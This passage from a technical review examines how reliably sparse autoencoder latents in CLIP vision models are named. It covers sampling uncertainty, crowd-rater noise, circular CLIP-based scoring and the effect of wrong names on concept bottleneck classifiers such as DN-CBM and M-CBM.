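The bins also differ in size, so an estimate for the whole dictionary has to weight them:

$$\hat e=0.24\,e_{\text{top}}+0.51\,e_{\text{middle}}+0.24\,e_{\text{bottom}}$$

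Here each $e$ is the share of wrong names among the five latents from that bin. A wrong name in the middle bin adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, and one in either of the other bins adds 5. Three wrong names out of 15 could therefore give an estimate from 15% to 31%, depending on which bins they are in.

Chance adds much more uncertainty. Suppose that all five names from one bin were right. If a share $e$ of the names in that bin is wrong, the probability of this result is $(1-e)^5$. The usual 95% interval keeps every value of $e$ for which the probability is at least 2.5%:

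$$(1-e)^5\ge 0.025\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e\le 1-0.025^{1/5}\approx 0.52$$

Even if all five latents checked in a bin have correct names, half the names in that bin could be wrong. Three wrong names in a simple random sample of 15 would give a confidence interval of 4% to 48% for the error rate. Estimating an error rate near 20% to within five percentage points would take about 250 latents.

A sample this small can still support a comparison if the difference is large. The link between alignment and consistency is more credible because it also appeared among the neurons. But the study can't show whether a few of a dictionary's names are wrong or almost half are.

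### The replication

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), confirms the core ideas of DN-CBM, but not to the extent that Rao and colleagues reported. Many active latents were misaligned with their names, and Byrman and colleagues conclude that DN-CBM's explanations lack faithfulness. This doesn't establish an error rate, but it concerns the latents that users encounter, since inactive latents contribute nothing to an explanation.

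The data may explain part of the difference. In February 2025, only about 68% of the roughly three million image links in CC3M still worked. Byrman and colleagues also used only one in ten images from Places365 to save computation.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the SAE so that the latents fit their names. An extra term pushes each latent's learned direction towards the CLIP embedding of its concept, and a "cosine coefficient" sets the strength of this term. With a coefficient of 1, the average cosine between the two reaches about 1. They found that $10^{-4}$ worked best, with an average of about 0.54 after 30 epochs.

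The training directly raises the alignment score, so the higher score is not itself evidence of better names. With a coefficient of 1, the dictionary would consist almost entirely of word embeddings, like SpLiCE's, regardless of which images activated the latents. Fine-tuning can improve a name only if the encoder adapts too. If a latent now adds the direction of "bridge" to the reconstruction, activating it on pictures of bridges should reduce the error, so training should tend to move its activations towards those pictures.

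The user study is better evidence that this happens. Participants found the fine-tuned concepts more interpretable, and the difference was statistically significant. Classification accuracy fell slightly.

### Names that people accepted or rejected

Two checks of other methods come closer to an error rate. Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of CLIP-Dissect's names for 500 neurons to be a good match, so the share that are not is between 30% and 39%, allowing for sampling error. Experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues accepted 75% of 60 explanations, so the share that fail could be from 15% to 38%.

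Neither figure applies directly to DN-CBM, because Oikarinen and Weng were judging their own method, on neurons, and Zhang and colleagues studied latents inside a language model. Still, based on the two figures, a quarter or a third of automatic names could plausibly fail a human check. A test that also penalised overly broad names would probably reject more.

Another way to avoid wrong names is to leave doubtful latents unnamed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) looks for the object category that covers the largest share of a latent's positive activations on 500 images. It left more than nine in ten of the sampled latents unnamed in every setting it tested, so it could not compare names between training runs.

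A latent for stripes or fog fits no object category but has an obvious name, so this result does not mean that nine in ten names from another method would be wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that 2.3% of latents passed their thresholds, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that 36.3% were below average on both of their scores. These figures all depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose, and none is a count of wrong names.

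### Raters make mistakes too

To catch a name that is too broad, raters have to look at images that do not activate the latent. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling a whole dataset for one neuron and one name costs about $600, with three raters per image. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", they found that 13% of crowd workers' answers disagreed with the correct labels.

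When raters are wrong about 13% of the time, false reports of a rare concept can far outnumber true ones. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard. One rater per image would produce about 6,500 false reports of lizards and 44 true ones. A majority vote among three raters cuts the error rate to 4.6% if their mistakes are independent, but still leaves about 2,300 false reports. Most SAE latents respond to rare things, so a correct name could look badly wrong in a test that relies on these ratings.

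Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduce the problem by taking the concept's rarity into account. If $k$ out of $m$ raters say that an image shows the concept, its probability of doing so is

$$P=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

where $\eta$ is the raters' error rate and $\beta$ the probability before anyone has looked. With $\eta=0.13$ and $\beta=0.01$, two yes votes out of three give a probability of only 6%, while three out of three give 75%.

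They save more money by choosing the images carefully. The correlation between a neuron's activations and a name depends mostly on images where both are far from their averages. They therefore show raters an image $x_i$ with probability

$$q(x_i)\propto\big|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i+\epsilon\big|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the standardised activation, $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's standardised estimate of how well the name fits, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Each answer then gets a weight that corrects for how often its image was likely to appear. This matches the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels, and the better handling of votes saves another factor of about five. Together they cut the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. The comparison covered neurons in two vision models, and linear explanations came out best overall.

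Noise also affected the crowdsourced study of Describe-and-Dissect, in which workers rated four descriptions of each neuron and then chose the best one. Bai and colleagues discarded just over a quarter of the 3,000 responses because the worker had rated another description higher than the one they chose. They also acknowledge that which images are shown can favour one method. They showed the images with the highest average activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, but images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

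### The word "depictions" beats every method

Comparing automatic names with existing human descriptions requires no new ratings. The annotations behind MILAN seem ideal for this because three people described each neuron. Bai and colleagues used them to compare Describe-and-Dissect, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 103 neurons from a ResNet-152. They included a neuron only if at least two of its three descriptions were fairly similar.

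They also tried giving every neuron the same name, "depictions". The table shows the average similarity to the human descriptions by three measures: the cosine between CLIP text embeddings, the cosine between MPNet sentence embeddings, and BERTScore. The last row shows how similar the human descriptions were to one another.

| Name | CLIP cosine | MPNet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
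| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| human descriptions, with one another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" scores better than all three methods on every measure, although it gives no information about any neuron. On MPNet and BERTScore, it is even closer to the human descriptions than they are to one another. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the annotators often disagreed. When three people describe the same images differently, a vague word can be moderately close to all three descriptions, while a specific, correct name may be close to only one.

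The measures also rank the methods differently. Describe-and-Dissect ranks first of the three on CLIP cosine and BERTScore but last on MPNet, where CLIP-Dissect ranks first. Bai and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on these annotations to compare methods. Their finding makes the scores that Hernandez and colleagues reported for MILAN weaker evidence, because those scores measured similarity to the same kind of annotations.

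Researchers could easily check any test of this type with a constant name. A correlation over real images would pass this check, because a name that fits every image equally well cannot predict which images activate a latent.

### When CLIP judges names that CLIP chose

Using the alignment score as evidence for a nearest-word name would be circular, because the rule picks the word with the highest score. Using the same CLIP model to measure how well the name fits the top images has the same problem.

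Suppose a latent responds to arch bridges, and an ideal judge would score "arch bridge" at 0.26 and "prague" at 0.22. If CLIP scores "arch bridge" correctly but "prague" 0.06 too high, at 0.28, the latent is named "prague". The same bias may then raise that name's score in the test. Choosing the highest score out of 20,000 makes this kind of error more likely, because words that CLIP overrates are more likely to be chosen.

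Scoring names with a model that had no part in choosing them can show whether a method does well only because the same model did both. Describe-and-Dissect uses a CLIP model to select descriptions, and Bai and colleagues use the same version of CLIP as one measure of how close the descriptions are to the true class names of ResNet-50's output neurons. On that measure, Describe-and-Dissect beats MILAN by 0.76 to 0.71. When the descriptions are scored with MPNet, which played no part in the selection, it leads by 0.46 to 0.28, and this lead evidently does not depend on CLIP having selected the descriptions it scored.

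SigLIP is a less independent judge, and it can affect tests with human raters. The crowdsourcing method of Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues uses SigLIP to choose images, which does little harm because the weights correct for it. But one version also uses SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability $\beta$, with a minimum of 0.001. If SigLIP wrongly gives an image that minimum, three yes votes out of three raise the probability only to 23%. A concept that SigLIP can't recognise may therefore fail even when all the raters see it. Linear explanations can use SigLIP to choose their concepts, so this version of the test could favour them.

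### Tests on units with known names

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units with known names, such as a classifier's output neurons. They paired these units with right and wrong names and checked whether each measure ranked the right pairs higher. Their summary score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every right pair ranks above every wrong one and close to 0 for random guesses. They averaged the scores over vision and language models.

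| Measure | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| correlation | 0.88 |
| cosine between activations and labels | 0.87 |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 |
| CoSy's form of AUC | 0.76 |
| difference in mean activation | 0.70 |
| recall, as in ratings of top images | 0.67 |
| correlation on top and random examples | 0.66 |

The good result for the cosine between activations and labels does not apply to the alignment score, which is a different cosine. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that the cosine in the table is sensitive to the unit's average activation, so they have reservations about relying on it.

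They trace most failures to rare concepts. Suppose a latent is active on 50 of 50,000 images, and its name fits those 50 and 50 others. The name is wrong for half the images it fits, which lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 but accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%. In their simulations, every measure except recall detected an overly broad name if the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. SAE training is designed to make latents active on far fewer inputs than that, so a measure that works for ordinary neurons may fail for latents.

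Tests on generated images miss names that are too specific, and their average scores are easy to misread as the share of names that are right. CSP's names averaged about 57% of the maximum activation, but a few excellent names and many poor ones could give the same average as a set of mediocre ones.

Unlike output neurons, latents do not come with correct names. Synthetic data can supply them, but it is simpler than photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points to SUB, a more realistic dataset of bird images with controlled substitutions of single concepts. However, its creators designed it for concept bottleneck models, and the paper describes testing SAEs against known answers on complex data as a remaining gap.

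The main results measure different things, and only the two percentages of accepted names are close to an error rate.

| Study | Quantity measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | ratings of consistency and name accuracy | 15 latents, 9 neurons, 22 raters | latents better on both, no count of wrong names |
| *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* | whether active latents match their names | latents of a replicated DN-CBM | many do not |
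| Oikarinen and Weng | names judged a good match | 500 neurons | 65.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | explanations that experts accepted | 60 explanations of latents | 75% |
| *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* | latents that no object category could name | latents sampled in each setting | more than 90% |
| Bai and colleagues | similarity to human descriptions | 103 neurons | "depictions" beats every method |
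| *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* | errors by crowd workers | names of 5 neurons, 9 raters per image | 13% |

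## What wrong names do to classifiers built on named latents

Rao and colleagues name latents to explain the decisions of their concept bottleneck model, DN-CBM. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models and distinguishes what a concept means from how the model detects it in the data. When a latent is mislabelled, the meaning of its name doesn't match what the latent detects.

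In DN-CBM, the score of class $r$ for an image is

$$s_r=\sum_{c} w_{cr}\,z_c$$

where $z_c$ is the activation of latent $c$ and $w_{cr}$ is the weight that training gives this latent for the class. Each product $w_{cr}z_c$ is a contribution, and an explanation lists the largest ones beside the latents' names. The classifier has no bias term, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. For two pictures of junkyards, the largest contribution comes from "corrosion". The next comes from "car" in one picture and "tractor" in the other, which matches what they show.

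### Accuracy does not depend on the names

No name appears in this formula or in the loss that sets the weights. Shuffling the 8,192 names would leave every prediction unchanged but turn the explanations into nonsense. DN-CBM's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its names are correct. With ResNet-50 it reaches 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's raw embeddings. On three other datasets, its scores range from 2.8 points below the probe to 0.1 above. The SAE evidently keeps almost everything a linear classifier needs.

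Other classifiers compute their scores from words, so changing the words changes the predictions, but the meaning of the words may contribute little to accuracy. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that adds GPT-3's descriptions of each class to CLIP's prompts, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". An image's score for a class is its average similarity to all of the class's prompts. The descriptions raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%. Replacing them with random words and strings of random characters gave 58.57%, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several prompts.

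This method has no bottleneck, and the class name stays in every prompt, so the result doesn't show that random words can replace the names of concepts. The descriptions do affect CLIP's predictions. Meaningless text did no harm, but giving each class the descriptions of another class lowered accuracy to 55.03%, below that of CLIP with no descriptions.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested a classifier closer to a bottleneck. They computed each image's cosine similarity with $K$ phrases and trained a linear classifier on those $K$ numbers alone. On the bird species of CUB, 512 phrases made of random English words worked as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. Reducing the number of phrases to 256 did little harm, but with 64, the classifier's accuracy on random words dropped sharply.

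Linear algebra explains why random phrases can work. Let $v$ be the image embedding, with $D$ coordinates and length 1, and let the rows of $T$ be the phrase embeddings, also of length 1. The scores are $s=Tv$. If $T$ contains $D$ linearly independent rows, its pseudo-inverse $T^{+}$ recovers $v$ from the scores, and any linear classifier on the embedding has an exact equivalent on the scores:

$$w^{\top}v=(w^{\top}T^{+})\,s$$

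Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. CLIP's text embeddings lie in a narrow cone, but random phrases can work as long as their embeddings are linearly independent. When there are fewer phrases than embedding coordinates, the scores no longer determine the embedding, and the choice of phrases matters more. DN-CBM has eight times as many latents as embedding coordinates, so high accuracy is unsurprising.

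### Wrong names in explanations

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) shows explanations from DN-CBM beside those from its own method. In DN-CBM's explanation for a picture of a bridegroom, the largest contributions come from "bridal" (6.42), "couple" (2.05) and "bejing" (1.12). For a skin lesion that DN-CBM correctly classified as melanoma, the explanation lists only "magnesium" and "ted".

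These examples come from the makers of a rival method, and the melanoma case is extreme. The two contributions were 0.05 and 0.03, and the model's confidence was 0.17, barely above the 0.14 that an even split over seven classes would give. Better names would not have made the diagnosis well founded. Still, the examples show what the misaligned names found in the replication of DN-CBM can look like to a user.

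A plausible wrong name, such as "lisbon" for the suspension-bridge latent, is more dangerous than an absurd one, such as "magnesium", because readers can tell from the absurd name alone that something is wrong. Even a good name can mislead in a particular case. Rao and colleagues found that their "plane" latent was active on a picture of an airport terminal, and they warn that latents can respond to things that merely accompany their concept.

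### Removing the background from a bird classifier

Names matter in practice when someone uses them to decide what to remove from a classifier. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, a dataset with two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The test images also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

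They trained a DN-CBM on these images, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and sorted the ten latents by name into two groups. The bird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" for landbirds, and "gull" and "ducks" for waterbirds. The other latents were "forest" and the unexplained "clic" for landbirds, and "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" for waterbirds. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with all ten latents and with each group alone.

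| Test images | All ten | Bird names only | Other names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

Keeping only the latents with bird names helped the classifier most on images with misleading backgrounds. With only the other latents, it was wrong on over 70% of those images, so it was relying mostly on the background. The names were therefore good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, and someone who had never seen the latents' images could have used them to choose the same latents.

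However, the edit depends only on which five latents have bird names, so swapping "sparrow" and "gull" would change nothing. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign the ten names to the ten latents, and $5!\times5!=14{,}400$ of them lead to the same edit. The experiment can show that the bird names as a group went mostly to latents that help recognise birds, but not that the "crow" latent responds to crows.

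The result also doesn't show whether every latent was sorted correctly. The name "Clic" doesn't indicate what the latent responds to, so sorting it with the backgrounds was a guess. If it responds to some kind of bird, removing it lowered accuracy, but the gain from removing the others would hide the loss. Removing one latent at a time would have tested this, and keeping five at random would have shown how much the names helped.

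After the edit, waterbirds still scored 20 points lower on land than on water, although only latents with bird names were left. Some of these latents may respond partly to the bird's usual surroundings, or CLIP may find birds harder to recognise in an unusual setting.

The ten latents with the largest weights are also a small and favourable sample. In a model with thousands of active latents, someone who wanted to remove bridges would search for bridge-related names and miss the bridge latent named "prague". Wrong names can therefore lead people to keep an unwanted cue as well as to remove a useful one.

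### Editing when the names are right

SpLiCE is a useful comparison because its dictionary entries cannot have wrong names. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights on "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero for the faces in CelebA and measured how well two kinds of classifier still recognised glasses and gender. One was a zero-shot classifier, which compares the rebuilt embedding with a sentence for each class, and the other was a linear probe, which learns from the word weights.

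| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The edit was fairly selective, especially for the zero-shot classifier, but it may have left information about glasses behind. Let $t$ be the embedding of the sentence about glasses, $c_j$ the vector of word $j$, $w_j$ its weight and $R$ the set of removed words. Before rescaling, and apart from a constant that is the same for every face, the rebuilt embedding's dot product with $t$ is

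$$\sum_{j\notin R} w_j\,(c_j\cdot t)$$

Every remaining word whose vector is close to $t$ still counts as evidence of glasses. "Sunglasses" is a likely example, and words for things that often appear with glasses could be others.

The accuracies don't show how much information about glasses remained. If half the faces wore glasses, guessing would score 0.50, and 0.69 would mean the classifier could still detect them fairly often. If few did, always answering "no glasses" would score far higher than 0.69, and the figure would be harder to interpret. The linear probe also kept the weights it had learned before the edit. A new probe trained on the edited decompositions might learn to recognise glasses from other words, so retraining is a better test of whether the information is gone.

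Bhalla and colleagues also edited a Waterbirds classifier, removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, so about three-quarters of the errors remained. Any background word missing from such a list stays in the classifier. Rao and colleagues instead kept only what they recognised as a bird. This is safer when many names are unclear, but it also discards useful latents whose names nobody understands.

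### Training detectors to match the names

De Santis and colleagues call a name "only a hypothesis" about a latent, and for this reason they don't use the SAE's latents as the bottleneck. Their method, M-CBM, uses the latents to propose concepts and then trains a new layer to detect them:

1. GPT-4.1 names each latent from ten images that activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Five of the inactive images are random and five closely resemble the active ones.
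2. The method merges names that mean nearly the same thing.
3. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. Half of them activate the latent.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels, and a sparse linear classifier uses its outputs.

This changes the effect of a wrong name. Suppose a latent responds to spider webs and gets the name "spider". DN-CBM would still use webs as evidence, under the name "spider". In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 would label the images for spiders, and the new layer would learn to detect spiders. The name would then be right, but the classifier might lose the information about webs.

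This works only if GPT-4.1 labels images according to the name. It also sees the latent's 25 top-activating images while labelling, which could lead it to label webs instead. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing five of the 25 images with images of another concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of images showing the other concept and 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. A misnamed latent is a harder case, because all 25 images may show the same concept, and not the one in the name.

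GPT-4.1's labels agreed with CUB's human labels only 69.5% of the time, though the human labels also contain many errors. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. On new bird images, the concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels well, with an average AUC of 0.90. This shows that the concepts are learnable and the labels are consistent, but the test counts GPT-4.1's mistakes as correct answers.

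### Information that passes through regardless of the name

A concept's score can carry information that has nothing to do with its name. Small differences in the score for "white belly" might help identify a species for reasons unrelated to bellies. This is called information leakage, and it lets a classifier be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless.

De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by restricting how many concepts contribute to a decision. For each image and class, they take the absolute value $u_k$ of every concept's contribution, sort these values from largest to smallest, and count how many they need to reach 95% of the total:

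$$\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u_{(s)}\ \ge\ 0.95\sum_{k}u_k\Big\}$$

The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to account for nearly all of the total contribution to a prediction. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first three are enough. At an NCC of 5, DN-CBM with ResNet-50 reached only 46.7% on ImageNet, so its 72.9% evidently depends on many latents. M-CBM reached 72.2%, but with a different backbone, so the gap between the methods doesn't measure the quality of their names.

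Limiting the NCC doesn't detect wrong names, since shuffling the names after training would leave the NCC unchanged. To test whether the names matter, De Santis and colleagues replaced them with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before GPT-4.1 labelled the images, and withheld the top-activating images. On CUB, the real names gave higher accuracy than the random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about the same accuracy at 10 or more.

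An earlier method, VLG-CBM, failed this test badly. It assigns concepts to classes and labels each concept only on images of its classes, so a detector can learn the class regardless of the concept's name. With random words as names and an NCC of about 1.5, it was nearly as accurate as the original network, so a short explanation does not guarantee that there is no leakage. Even M-CBM's accuracy with random names remained well above chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not eliminate the problem.

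Replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model that gave more generic names, lowered M-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on CUB. Poor naming can therefore lower accuracy in M-CBM, which it cannot do in DN-CBM. But InternVL3.5 also labelled the images, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the names.
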